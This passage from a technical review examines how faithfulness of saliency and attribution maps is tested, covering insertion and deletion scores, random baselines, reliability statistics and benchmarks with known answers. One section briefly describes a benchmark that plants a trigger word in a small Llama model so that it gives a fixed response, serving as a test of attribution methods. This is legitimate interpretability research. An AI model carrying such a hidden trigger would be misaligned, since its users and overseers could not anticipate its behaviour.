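They propose replacing the older tests with inpainting. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, repaints the top-scoring patches to show the class that the network ranked second. The map gets credit only if the network then predicts that class, whereas the older tests count any change, even to an unrelated class such as "jigsaw puzzle". The same method then makes a second map for the repainted image, and the credit is the share of this second map's top pixels that lie in the repainted area or already ranked highly for the second class.

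Part of the larger distance may come from the image generator. It does not work well when painting an object into isolated pixels, so Cohen and colleagues use patches 16 pixels wide, but randomly chosen patches are still scattered. A random map with its patches in one block would be a fairer control. The credit rule is also flawed, because a method that produces the same map for every image and class gets full credit whenever the prediction changes as intended. Its second map always has the same top pixels as its first.

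The 22 participants in a user study mostly preferred the map that inpainting ranked first to the one that an older test ranked first. Cohen and colleagues take this as a sign that their score captures both faithfulness and plausibility, but people's preferences are evidence only of plausibility. The inpainting test works only for classes that the generator can draw, which were 661 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes for ResNet-50 and VGG.

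For language models, Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, compare each map with random selections of words from the same text. They keep the top-scoring 20% of the tokens, delete or replace the rest, and calculate how much of the prediction survives:

(s(kept) − s(empty)) / (s(full) − s(empty))

where s is the model's score for its original prediction. If the full text scores 0.78, the kept words 0.72 and an empty text 0.50, the result is 0.22/0.28, or 79%. They repeat this for 50 random sets of the same size. The win rate is the share of these sets that the map beats, and the p-value is

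(1 + number of random sets that do at least as well) / 51

In the example, the map beats 46 of the 50 sets, a win rate of 92%. The p-value is 5/51, or about 0.10, so even this high win rate is weak evidence for a single text.

One study tested attention and gradient maps on seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, using four English datasets. When the remaining words were deleted, the win rate was below 50% in 18 of the 56 combinations of model, dataset and map type, a result the study calls "anti-faithful". Gradient maps account for 14 of the 18, but that is half of the 28 combinations with gradient maps, and maps with no information would also fall below 50% about half the time. Nine of the 18 win rates are within five points of 50%.

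Some of the other failures are too large to dismiss. GPT-2's gradient maps won only 29.5% of the time on e-SNLI, a version of the sentence-pair task SNLI. For a film review with the words "gorgeous, witty, seductive", Llama 3.1's gradient map picked out "a" and lost to every random set. But its gradient maps won 97.2% of the time on e-SNLI, so the failures don't apply to gradient maps in general.

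Comparing a map with random words from the same text seems to cancel out only part of the effect of unnatural text, even though the test alters both in the same way. For Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, attention maps had a win rate of 86.4% when the other words were deleted, but 42.6% when passages from other examples replaced them. Gradient maps stayed at about 83% in both tests. Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting both results and treating the gap as a measure of uncertainty. Win rates also vary with the wording of the prompt. Three prompts for GPT-2 on e-SNLI gave gradient win rates of 14.7%, 24.0% and 68.6%, although a new prompt can also change how the model uses the text.

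The number of random sets limits what a significance test can detect. For BERT, an older language model, Basu and Chakraborty used 100 random sets per text, so the smallest possible p-value was 1/101. They also corrected for testing many texts at once, with a threshold of 10% false discoveries. With 500 texts, this means that either at least 50 texts count as significant or none do. Integrated gradients had no significant texts in any of the five datasets, but it could still have beaten every random set on up to 49 texts in each dataset of 500. More random sets would make these results easier to interpret.

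### Keeping the same amount of the input

A random map can even get the best score if the test keeps more of the input for it than for other maps. In soft tests, each token's score, from 0 to 1, is the probability that the test keeps the token instead of setting its internal representation to zero, so a map with higher average scores keeps more tokens. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* measured this for Llama on film reviews. In the table, a higher score is better because it means the kept tokens preserve more of the model's prediction.

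| Map | Average number of words kept | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 80 | 0.132 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |
| Gradient | 21 | 0.087 |
| Gradient times input | 19 | 0.086 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 |

Grad-ELLM, the paper's own method, combines gradients with attention. The random map beat every other method in the comparison, evidently because it kept about four times as many words as the gradient maps.

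The paper's solution is to raise every score in a map to a power α, chosen so that the average matches a target π:

(1/m) · Σᵢ sᵢ^α = π

where m is the number of tokens. Suppose one map gives three words the scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and another gives them 0.81, 0.36 and 0.09. The ranking is the same, but the first map keeps 1.8 words on average and the second only 1.26. With a target of 0.42, α is 2 for the first map and 1 for the second, and the two become identical. The test then repeats this for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and takes the area under the curve. One limitation is that a score of exactly 0 stays at 0 for any positive α, so a map with many zeros can't reach a high target.

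After this correction, the random map came last on average in the test that keeps high-scoring words, for both Llama and Mistral. In the test that removes them, the random map beat three methods on one model, and both the plain gradient and gradient times input on the other. Grad-ELLM had the best average on both models, but on one of them its lead depends on one dataset, BoolQ, whose scores are several times larger than the others. Without BoolQ, it drops to fourth. The paper also notes that real maps beat the random one only when the target was above about 0.5. It does not establish whether the models need that much context or the maps rank the most important words in the wrong order.

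### Repeating the score across images

A method can score higher on average and still score lower on many images. Suppose method A's score exceeds method B's by 0.02 on average, and the difference varies between images with a standard deviation of 0.10. Over 10,000 images, the standard error of the average difference is 0.001, so A's lead is very unlikely to be due to chance. But if the differences follow a normal distribution, A scores higher on only about 58% of the images. This is enough reason to choose A as the default method, but not to trust its map over B's for a particular image.

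Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, measured this with tools from psychological testing, where researchers also lack a true answer to compare scores with. They treat each image as a judge that ranks the saliency methods, and calculate how well the judges agree using Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

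Identical rankings give an alpha of 1, and random rankings give about 0. Researchers often consider values below 0.65 unreliable. With only two methods and many images, the formula reduces to (2q − 1)², where q is the share of images on which the first method wins. In the example, q is 58%, which gives an alpha of about 0.03. For alpha to reach 0.65, q would have to be about 90%.

They trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 to 86% accuracy and tested four methods on all 10,000 test images: the unsigned gradient, gradient times input, deep Taylor decomposition (a relative of layer-wise relevance propagation) and DeepSHAP, which builds on DeepLift. They also included an edge detector, which ignores the network, as a control. Two of the scores measure the average fall in output as up to 100 of the 1,024 pixels are replaced, one starting with the most salient pixels and the other with the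 least salient. The third replaces one pixel at a time and correlates the fall in output with the pixel's saliency. The table gives alpha for the four methods, with the value including the edge detector in brackets.

| Score | Mean colour | Random colours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highest-scoring pixels first | 0.37 (0.48) | 0.13 (0.22) |
| Lowest-scoring pixels first | 0.23 (0.24) | 0.28 (0.28) |
| One pixel at a time | 0.04 (0.18) | 0.09 (0.10) |

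No value is close to 0.65, and the highest, 0.48, is that high partly because the edge detector consistently ranked low. The averages over all the images were still very precise, as in the example above.

Even a perfect score could have a low alpha, because it would rank the methods inconsistently if gradient times input were more faithful on some images and DeepSHAP on others. Tomsett and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of the model, the method and the score, and they present their results for one network as an illustration of what can go wrong. Whatever the cause of a low alpha, the average ranking is a poor guide to which map is best for a new image.

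They also correlated different methods' scores across images. Excluding the edge detector, the average correlation was 0.13 to 0.18 when testing one pixel at a time and 0.47 to 0.67 when removing the highest-scoring pixels first. They treat a high correlation as a sign of reliability, but it could also mean that the score depends more on the image than on the map.

A different kind of test produced more consistent rankings. Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, arranged ImageNet photographs in mosaics like the two-by-two grids of Rao and colleagues, but with two photographs from the class to be explained. Their basic score, precision, is again the share of a map's positive values that fall on the correct photographs. For maps with signs, they defined further scores, such as:

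- **Sensitivity:** the share of the total size of the values on the correct photographs that is positive.
- **Specificity:** the share of the total size of the values on the other photographs that is negative.

The next table gives alpha on ResNet-50 for the four methods with signed maps: integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation, SHAP and B-cos (a modified network that produces its own maps).

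| Mosaics | Precision | Sensitivity | Specificity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All ImageNet classes | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| Cats and sports cars | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Two similar breeds of dog | 0.24 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

Fresz and colleagues conclude that these scores are reliable enough to help choose a method, and they count the higher alpha of the additional scores as an advantage. But the last row suggests otherwise. They included the two breeds because they expected the network to be unable to tell them apart, which should give near-random scores. Yet sensitivity and specificity each ranked the methods in almost the same order for every mosaic, probably because the methods differ in how many positive values they produce. If 90% of a map's total is positive in every part of the mosaic, its sensitivity is 0.9 and its specificity 0.1, wherever the object is. B-cos maps have hardly any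 negative values, and their specificity was close to 0. A high alpha can therefore come from a consistent difference between methods that is unrelated to faithfulness.

Precision doesn't have this flaw, but Fresz and colleagues point out that a map with a single positive pixel in the right photograph would get a perfect score. Integrated gradients scored close to 0.5 on most of their measures, about what random guessing would give. But its precision was above 0.5 on the mosaics of cats and cars, so its maps carried some information.

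### Agreement between scores

If two scores measure faithfulness, an image whose map does well on one should tend to do well on the other. Tomsett and colleagues checked this separately for each of the four methods and the edge detector. One of the scores measures how much the output falls when the lowest-scoring pixels are removed. A smaller fall is better, so this score should correlate negatively with the other two.

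| Scores compared | Expected sign | Correlations found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One pixel at a time; highest first | positive | 0.00 to 0.34 |
| One pixel at a time; lowest first | negative | −0.22 to −0.09 |
| Highest first; lowest first | negative | 0.11 to 0.77 |
| Highest first with mean colour; with random colours | positive | 0.57 to 0.77 |

The third row has the wrong sign for every map. A likely explanation is that the network's output falls easily on some images, whichever pixels the test removes. On these images, a map does well when the test removes the highest-scoring pixels first and badly when it removes the lowest-scoring pixels first. Comparing each map with random removal orders on the same image, as Basu and Chakraborty do with text, would reduce this effect.

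The average rankings conflicted too. The edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition did best when the lowest-scoring pixels were replaced first. Tomsett and colleagues explain that both give low scores to large areas of uniform colour, which the mean colour can replace without removing much information. Gradient times input and DeepSHAP did worse than a random order in this test, because their lowest scores are large negative values, which mark evidence against the class, rather than values near zero. On most images the network's confidence was already close to its maximum, so removing this evidence couldn't raise it much. On the 1,600 images where its confidence was 0.8 or less, both methods did better than the random order.

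They recommend that anyone proposing a score should look for ways to game it. The edge detector's map, for example, can do well on one of these scores without containing any information about the network.

### Optimising a map for the score

Møller and colleagues train Ra-NEM to do well on insertion and deletion. They argue that if the areas under these curves are an accepted measure of faithfulness, optimising them directly is more principled than using heuristics and hoping for a good score. The worry is that such a map scores well because it was trained to, so its score is no longer evidence of anything else.

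The table gives insertion minus deletion on 1,000 ImageNet images. NEMt is an earlier method that also trains a network to produce maps.

| Network | Ra-NEM | Best other method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 0.607 | 0.568 (RISE) |
| ConvNeXt | 0.468 | 0.440 (NEMt) |
| Vision transformer | 0.506 | 0.456 (integrated gradients) |
| VGG16 | 0.395 | 0.532 (RISE) |

Ra-NEM learns from 10,000 other images and then has to predict the map of a new one. It came fifth on VGG16, so it doesn't win automatically. Its leads over RISE on ResNet-50 and over integrated gradients on the transformer didn't reach the strict significance level (p < 0.001) that nearly all the other comparisons met.

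It also doesn't depend much on training with the same replacement values as the test. The test uses zeros and blur, but a version trained only with random noise scored 0.465 on ConvNeXt, almost the same as the full version.

This answers the narrow worry about replacement values, but not the broader one that any removal score may reward something other than faithfulness. Møller and colleagues offer three further checks, none of which settles it:

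- Ra-NEM needs to remove fewer pixels than RISE or integrated gradients to change the prediction (17% of the image on ResNet-50, against 24% and 31%). This is another removal test that sets pixels to zero, so success on it is not independent evidence.
- Its maps change least on average when the input changes slightly. A map that never changed would do even better.
- Its maps change almost completely when the weights of the explained network are random. But Ra-NEM reads that network's internal activations, and random weights produce activations unlike any it saw in training, so its map would probably change whether or not it was faithful before.

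Whether it is legitimate to optimise a map for the insertion score depends partly on what the score is for. If the aim is to find which pixels preserve the output when the rest are replaced by blur, the score measures exactly that, and optimising it is fine. If the score is a proxy for which pixels the network used on the original image, optimising it makes it less trustworthy, because optimisation also finds maps that score well without identifying those pixels. The masks that made a network recognise hundreds of classes in a black image are an extreme example. In that case, an optimised map needs a test it wasn't trained on, preferably one that doesn't involve removing pixels.

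### Overlap with a marked region

Medical researchers often have an expert's outline of the tumour and check whether the saliency map falls inside it. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, show why this can't replace a test of faithfulness. They trained a ResNet-50 to distinguish three types of brain tumour, using 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients. They compared it with a second version, also trained to make the Grad-CAM map of a flipped or cropped image match the original image's map after the same flip or crop. They didn't use the tumour outlines to train either version.

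| Measure | Ordinary training | With the added objective |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highest-scoring pixel inside the tumour | 27.24% | 36.02% |
| Share of the map inside the tumour | 11.17% | 18.01% |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Removing whole regions (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Both overlap measures improved for all three tumour types. Of the faithfulness scores, one improved, one got worse and one stayed the same. Insertion minus deletion was 0.37 for both versions. A paper that reported only overlap and insertion could have presented the new maps as better in every respect.

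These figures don't show that faithfulness stayed the same. The added objective changed the network as well as its maps, so a difference in deletion scores may reflect how easily each network's confidence falls. The changes in insertion and deletion scores are also no larger than the variation between the five groups of patients. Akter and colleagues conclude only that better overlap did not consistently improve faithfulness scores.

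Basu and Chakraborty found a similar lack of agreement between scores in text. On e-SNLI, they compared each map's win rate with how much the map overlapped the words people had marked as the reason for the answer. The absolute correlation never exceeded 0.04 across three language models and both types of map.

The brain scans also show how overlap could be misleading. Earlier work found that the type of tumour in this dataset can be predicted from parts of the image outside the tumour, partly because of how the slices were chosen. For pituitary tumours, the ordinary network was right 94.87% of the time, but only 3.21% of its Grad-CAM map lay inside the tumour. The map may be poor, or the network may be using the surrounding anatomy. If the network is using the anatomy, a map confined to the tumour would get a perfect overlap score, but the doctor could not tell from it that the network was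 relying on a shortcut.

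## Testing maps on models whose reasoning is known

The brain scans left open whether the map was poor or the network was looking outside the tumour. A known-answer test avoids this uncertainty by fixing in advance what the model has to look at:

1. Build a task in which only one feature can give the right label.
2. Train a model until it is accurate.
3. Change that feature, and separately everything else, to confirm which of them the model uses.
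4. Make the map and check whether it highlights the feature.

Yona and Greenfeld's half-digits and added shapes followed much the same plan, though they judged the maps mostly by eye.

### Forcing the model to use the cue

A model may not use a cue that has been planted in its data. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, give the example of X-rays from a general hospital and a cancer centre, where only the cancer centre prints a timestamp on its images. A network could detect cancer from the timestamp or from the medical signs alone.

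Their solution is to make the original labels unreliable. In a two-class task, they keep each label with probability r and flip it otherwise, then add the cue according to the new label. A model that ignores the cue has an expected accuracy of at most

max(r, 1 − r)

With r = 0.5 the labels are coin tosses, so a model that gets 95% of new images right must be using the cue.

Some earlier benchmarks lacked this safeguard. In one, the background of a photograph revealed whether it showed a dog or a bird, so the correct map was supposed to highlight only the background. Zhou and colleagues found that a network trained on those photographs could also classify the animals without the background. They raise a similar objection to *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019), which compares maps between pairs of models and pairs of inputs. A network that can already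 classify every scene by its background need not use an added object, even if the object correlates with the label.

For their own test, Zhou and colleagues trained 100 ResNet-34 networks on pairs of similar bird species, with coin-toss labels and one of five cues: a watermark, blurring, pixel noise, or a change in brightness or hue. They kept the 70% of networks with an accuracy above 95% and measured the share of each map that fell on the region F where the cue could appear:

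Σ_{i in F} |sᵢ| / Σᵢ |sᵢ|

where sᵢ is the score of pixel i. The share should be close to 1, but none of the five methods achieved this consistently. The methods were the gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, SHAP and LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's responses to altered inputs. SHAP did best, with an average share of 69% when the region covered 40% of the image. A random map would have scored 40%.

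The maps often highlighted a watermark when it was present, but when it was absent they did not highlight the place where it would have been. A network can learn to answer "species B" when there is no watermark, and its evidence is then an ordinary-looking patch of the photograph. Zhou and colleagues therefore count that patch as part of what a correct map should highlight.

### Scoring a map against the answer

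Suppose 5 of an image's 100 patches are decisive, and a map highlights 5 patches, 3 of them decisive. Precision, the share of highlighted patches that are decisive, is 3/5. Recall, the share of decisive patches that are highlighted, is also 3/5. Five patches picked at random would include 5 × 5/100 = 0.25 decisive ones on average, and would include three or more only about once in 1,700 tries. The map clearly contains information about the model, but it misses two decisive patches and highlights two that don't matter.

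The share used by Zhou and colleagues can give a less favourable result for the same map. Suppose the three correct patches score 10 each, the two wrong ones 9 each, and the other 95 patches, including the two decisive ones the map missed, 1 each. The total is then 143, and the five decisive patches hold 32 of it, or 22%. A uniform map would give 5%, and the ideal is 100%.

The comparison with chance also assumes that the cue's position varies between images. If the cue is always in the top left corner, a map that highlights that corner in every image covers all five patches without containing any information about the model. Moving the cue solves this problem but exposes a weakness of the plain gradient.

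### Large gradients in the wrong place

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested the assumption behind unsigned gradient maps, that features with larger gradients matter more for the model's prediction than features with smaller ones. They began with real photographs and a variant of remove-and-retrain called DiffROAR:

DiffROAR(k) = accuracy with only the top k% of pixels − accuracy with only the bottom k%

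Each accuracy comes from a new network trained on images with the other pixels set to zero. A positive value supports the assumption and a negative value contradicts it. A random order gives 0 on average.

Researchers compared ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones. Adversarial training uses images altered slightly to cause errors, so that small alterations no longer change the network's output much.

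| Data and network | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SVHN (house numbers), fully connected | positive | positive and higher |
| Fashion-MNIST, fully connected | about the same as a random order | positive |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | negative when k is below 40% | largely positive |
| ImageNet-10, ResNet-18 | negative when k is below 40% | largely positive |

So for the two ordinary ResNets, the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful to a new network than those with the largest. When 20% of the pixels were kept, three other convolutional networks scored roughly −5, 1 and 2 percentage points after ordinary training, and about 15 after adversarial training.

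DiffROAR has the usual weaknesses of retraining. It assumes the new networks learn the same features as the original, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge. The positions of the remaining pixels could also reveal the class, as Rong and colleagues found for other maps. Replacing the removed pixels with random noise instead of zeros didn't change the results on CIFAR-10, but noise may leave those positions just as visible.

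In the BlockMNIST dataset, it is known which part of each image determines the class. Each image has two blocks, stacked in random order. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other, called the null block, always contains the same square pattern and so gives no information about the class. Ordinary and adversarially trained networks both reached 99.99% accuracy, and setting the null block to zero changed almost none of their predictions. Yet the gradient maps of the ordinary networks highlighted both blocks, while those of the adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit.

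Shah and colleagues call this feature leakage, meaning that the map of one image also highlights places where the digit appears in other images. To test this explanation, they trained ordinary networks on a version of the dataset with the digit always at the top. The gradient maps then highlighted only the digit, as the explanation predicts.

They also proved a version of the result for a simplified dataset. An input has d blocks. One of the first d/2 blocks, chosen at random, contains the signal y·u, where y is the class (+1 or −1) and u is a fixed vector of length 1. Every block also contains a little noise, and the last d/2 blocks never contain anything else. The theorem concerns a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, in the limit of infinite width. It states that some classifier with the largest possible margin has, for every input,

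- a gradient of the same nonzero size in each of the first d/2 blocks
- a gradient of zero in each of the last d/2 blocks

The gradient therefore shows where the signal can occur, but not where it is in this input. The theorem guarantees that such a classifier exists, not that training will find it. But in an experiment with 10,000 hidden units, the trained network showed the same pattern.

A linear model shows that this failure comes from measuring sensitivity rather than contribution. The model has ten inputs, all zero except for one of the first five, which is 1 or −1 depending on the class. Its output, f = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅, always matches the class. If the signal is x₃ = 1, the gradient is 1 for each of the first five inputs. This correctly measures sensitivity, since raising x₁ by 0.1 would raise the output as much as raising x₃ by 0.1, but the whole output comes from x₃. Gradient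 times input measures contribution correctly here, giving x₃ a score of 1 and every other input a score of 0.

The same model also suggests why adversarial training helps. An attacker who can change each input by 0.35, the limit in the experiment, can lower the sum by 1.75 and turn an output of 1 into −0.75. To withstand this, a network has to ignore small values, which makes its gradient zero at the empty positions. The gradient map improves because the network has changed, so adversarial training doesn't help explain an ordinary network. The adversarially trained networks were also less accurate on unaltered images.

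Choosing a contribution map doesn't always prevent leakage. On BlockMNIST, integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation and occlusion also highlighted the null block. This is surprising for occlusion, which directly measures how covering part of the image changes the score. Either the covering patch introduced a misleading shape, or the null block did affect the score without changing the predicted class. In the second case, some of the apparent leakage would accurately describe the network.

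### When several objects decide the label

All the tasks so far have a single decisive feature. In *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022) studied decisions that depend on several. Their benchmark, SMERF, uses black images of 64 by 64 pixels with up to three white objects in random places: a letter (A or B), a large box of 10 by 10 pixels and a small box of 4 by 4. The possible combinations of objects give 12 groups of images. The researchers chose a label for each group, which set the rule that a network had to learn.

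Two of the seven rules are simple, with the label depending only on the large box or only on the letter. The other five are complex. One gives a positive label only if both boxes are present, and the other four are conditional. Under one of these, the label depends on the small box if the large box is present, and otherwise on the letter.

They then tested each network on new images from every group. Accuracy was at least 90% in each group and close to 100% in most. Because some groups differ by only one object, these results show which objects change the label.

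They tested ten leading saliency methods, some in several versions, and measured the share of each map that fell on the relevant objects. A share above one half counted as a success. The table shows the averages.

| Methods | Simple rules | Complex rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient, SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation | below half | below half |
| Integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation, DeepLift | above half | just about half |
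| Grad-CAM, DeepSHAP | above half | below half |

The methods did much worse on some groups of images than on average. On the complex rules, only a version of layer-wise relevance propagation succeeded in every group that contained both relevant and irrelevant objects, and only on the rule that requires both boxes. Under the conditional rule above, 13 of 15 method versions did worst on images that contained the large box and the letter B. The letter had no effect on the label in those images, but most maps gave it a larger share of their total saliency than they gave the box. Even under simple rules, the maps got worse as more irrelevant objects appeared.

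Integrated gradients, one of the better methods, highlighted essentially every object under every rule. People make saliency maps to work out what rule a model follows, but a user who didn't already know the rule couldn't have worked it out from these maps.

The design favours gradient times input and integrated gradients with a black baseline, because both always give the black background a score of zero. The plain gradient can give it a nonzero score, which may be correct if changing the background would affect the output. The measure also favours large objects. Suppose only the small box matters, and a map gives each of its 16 pixels five times the score of each of the large box's 100 pixels. The small box then gets 80 of 180 units, or 44%, so the map counts as unsuccessful even though it ranks every relevant pixel first.

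These points affect the ranking of the methods more than they affect the decline from simple to complex rules, since the tests of both kinds of rule used the same background and objects. Kim and colleagues also found the decline with two larger networks, AlexNet and VGG16. Adversarial training improved the results of the gradient and SmoothGrad under simple rules, in line with Shah and colleagues' findings, but all the methods still did worse under complex ones. When photographs of baseball stadiums replaced the black background, every method's result for its worst group was far below one half, even under simple rules.

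### Networks built by hand

A trained network may learn a slightly different rule from the intended one. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by setting the weights directly, so that each small network carries out one known kind of reasoning. It then compares each map with the scores expected from setting inputs to a reference value, usually 0. The table gives the mean squared error for five of these networks, where lower is better.

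| Behaviour of the network | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients | Shapley value sampling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weighted sum | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| One feature cancels another | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0.055 |
| One feature changes another's weight | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.073 |
| A value of zero has a meaning | 11.899 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Logical OR | 3.287 | 0.000 | 0.010 |

(Shapley value sampling estimates Shapley-Shubik scores from a random sample of orders.)

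Gradient times input and integrated gradients can both miss cancellation between features, as in the function f = ReLU(x − 10c). With x = 3, the output is 3 when c = 0 and 0 when c = 1. The derivatives are 0 at (3, 1) and all along the line to it from (0, 0), so both methods give each feature a score of 0. These scores suggest that neither feature mattered, even though c cancelled x. Averaging each feature's effect over both orders of adding the features gives x a score of 1.5 and c a score of −1.5, which shows that they had opposing effects.

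Shapley sampling does worse in the third row, but this may not be a mistake, because the benchmark had to choose one of several reasonable ways to divide the credit.

Hand-built networks can also expose faulty software. DeepLift had a mean error of 62.9 on a network where some inputs have no effect on the class probabilities. Lee and colleagues traced this to a normalisation step that the popular Captum library applied in the wrong place. When they corrected this, the error fell to zero. On an ordinary network, researchers could easily have mistaken the faulty scores for a surprising finding about the model.

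*XAI-Units* also includes a test for language models that uses a planted trigger. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model to produce a fixed response whenever a chosen word appeared in the prompt, then measured how much of each map fell on that word. In the more reliable of two versions, deleting one feature at a time scored 1.00, Shapley sampling 0.67 and integrated gradients 0.04. It makes sense that deletion does well, because removing the trigger word stops the response. Lee and colleagues suggest that integrated gradients fails because there is no meaningful halfway point between two words.

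This approach can be scaled up. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes methods that compile a simple program into a network's weights, and others that train a conventional network to follow a chosen explanation.

### A known answer to which question?

Even with a known model, researchers have to choose whether a benchmark measures sensitivity or contribution. In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) trained a network on tables with three features, each with values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. They defined a feature's true importance as the change in output when the feature's value drops by one step. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the unsigned gradient scored 0.98 and integrated gradients scored 0.64.

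This doesn't mean that integrated gradients misrepresented the network. A step of 0.01 is a small change, so the test measures sensitivity, not contribution.

The image test by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues uses larger changes. It builds on FunnyBirds, a set of images of artificial birds. Researchers can remove a wing or a beak without leaving a gap because they know what lies behind it. The training images include birds with missing parts, so the network is already familiar with this kind of change. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues turned the birds into black-and-white silhouettes and measured each part's importance by how much the network's output fell when they removed it.

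| Method | Agreement with the true scores | Separating relevant from other pixels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | 0.378 | 0.500 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.380 | 0.510 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.932 |

In the second column, 0.5 is chance level. LIME scores so well there because the tested version starts by dividing the image into regions, which separates the bird from the background. It has the lowest agreement in the first column because it doesn't identify the right parts of the bird.

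### Do the results carry over?

The model in these tests may use a cue that nobody planned. Coin-toss labels prevent it from reaching high accuracy using the original features, and changing one object at a time confirms what affects the predicted label. But most of these checks record only the predicted label. If one class score falls from 8 to 6 while the other stays at 1, the predicted label doesn't change, even though the first score has fallen by a quarter. Recording the scores as well would have shown whether the null block in BlockMNIST affected the network.

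Without such a check, a failure can have two explanations. In the image tests of Lee and colleagues, about 95% of the scores fell on the object for a convolutional network, but only about 70% for a vision transformer. Every background appeared equally often with every object, so the background could not help classify the images. The transformer may have responded to the background anyway, or the maps may have been wrong.

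Another objection is that planted cues are simpler than real reasoning. Kim and colleagues reply that results on easy tasks are roughly an upper bound on how well the maps work, since the maps got worse with more complex rules and natural backgrounds. This is a good reason to take failures seriously, but there are exceptions. For example, integrated gradients did worse on the hand-built network with cancelling features (an error of 0.175) than on a trained one (0.060), perhaps because training spreads the conflict over many neurons.

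More varied tasks also help. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, use rendered scenes of 3 to 10 objects with about 140,000 questions, such as what colour a particular object is. The correct region changes with the question while the image stays the same, so a map can't succeed by outlining everything. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places small shapes on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books to test whether coarse maps can locate them. Both benchmarks treat the relevant objects as the correct answer on the grounds that the background can't help the model. This is plausible, but it is weaker evidence than testing what each trained model responds to.

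Success on a constructed task may not carry over to a real one, and this is the hardest objection to answer. Lee and colleagues accept this for hand-built networks, and Miró-Nicolau and colleagues describe such tests as a complement to evaluation in real applications. Even a small change to the task can change the result. On BlockMNIST, the plain gradient passes when the digit is always at the top but fails when it can also appear at the bottom. A pass therefore shows only that a method can find this kind of cue in this kind of network. A failure disproves the general claim that the method finds whatever a model uses, but it doesn't prove that the method's map of another network is wrong.

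The built task should therefore resemble the real one as closely as possible. Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" before analysing the actual model, in which developers train models that must use a known feature and check that their chosen method finds it. For text, Sarpong and Commey similarly describe adding a known shortcut word, verifying that the model relies on it, and checking whether the map ranks it near the top. For the X-ray classifier, developers could take their own scans, randomise the labels, print a timestamp on the positive ones and train the same architecture. They would then know whether their method, with their preprocessing, can detect a timestamp, and whether it can detect when a timestamp's absence caused a negative result.

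## Comparing what the gradient predicts with what the model does

A dry run tests a saliency method on models trained for the purpose. Testers can also check a gradient on the model they want to explain, because a gradient makes a numerical prediction. If the input changes by a small amount d, the output should change by about

g · d = Σᵢ gᵢdᵢ

where g is the list of derivatives at the input. Running the model on the changed input shows how good the prediction was, and this requires no list of the features the model uses.

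### How to run the test

1. Choose one output, such as the raw score of the predicted class, and compute its gradient. Keep the signs and the original scale, because taking absolute values, clipping or rescaling destroys the prediction.
2. Choose a family of changes, such as darkening one patch or adding noise to the whole image, before seeing any results.
3. Apply each change at several sizes, for example 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 100% of the full change, and record how far the output moves.
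4. At each size, compute the relative error over all the changes:

Σ (actual change − predicted change)² / Σ (actual change)²

An error of 0 means every prediction was exact. Always predicting "no change" gives an error of 1, so a gradient with a higher error is worse than assuming the output stays the same. If the output never changes, the ratio is undefined and the tester has to report the plain differences instead.

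A correctly computed gradient should accurately predict the effect of a small enough change, so the useful result is how large the change can be before the prediction becomes inaccurate. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the region where the gradient is faithful as tiny, but its extent depends on the model. If the slope of a smooth function changes by at most L per unit of distance, the prediction for a change of length r is off by at most Lr²/2. A ReLU network consists of linear pieces, so the gradient's prediction is exact until the change switches a unit on or off. Even then, the prediction may remain useful. *Uncertainty propagation in auto-regressive random neural network models* (2026) reports that linear approximations gave accurate statistical predictions for fairly large changes in networks with leaky ReLU units, which shrink negative numbers instead of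 replacing them with zero.

The earlier one-variable example for integrated gradients, which simplifies to f(x) = min(x, 1), shows how a gradient can be exact and still mislead. At x = 2, the gradient of f is 0, but its average slope between x = 0 and x = 2 is 1/2.

| Change in x | Actual change in output | Predicted from the gradient | Predicted from the average slope |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
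| −0.1 | 0 | 0 | −0.05 |
| −1 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| −1.5 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.75 |
| −2 (removal) | −1 | 0 | −1 |

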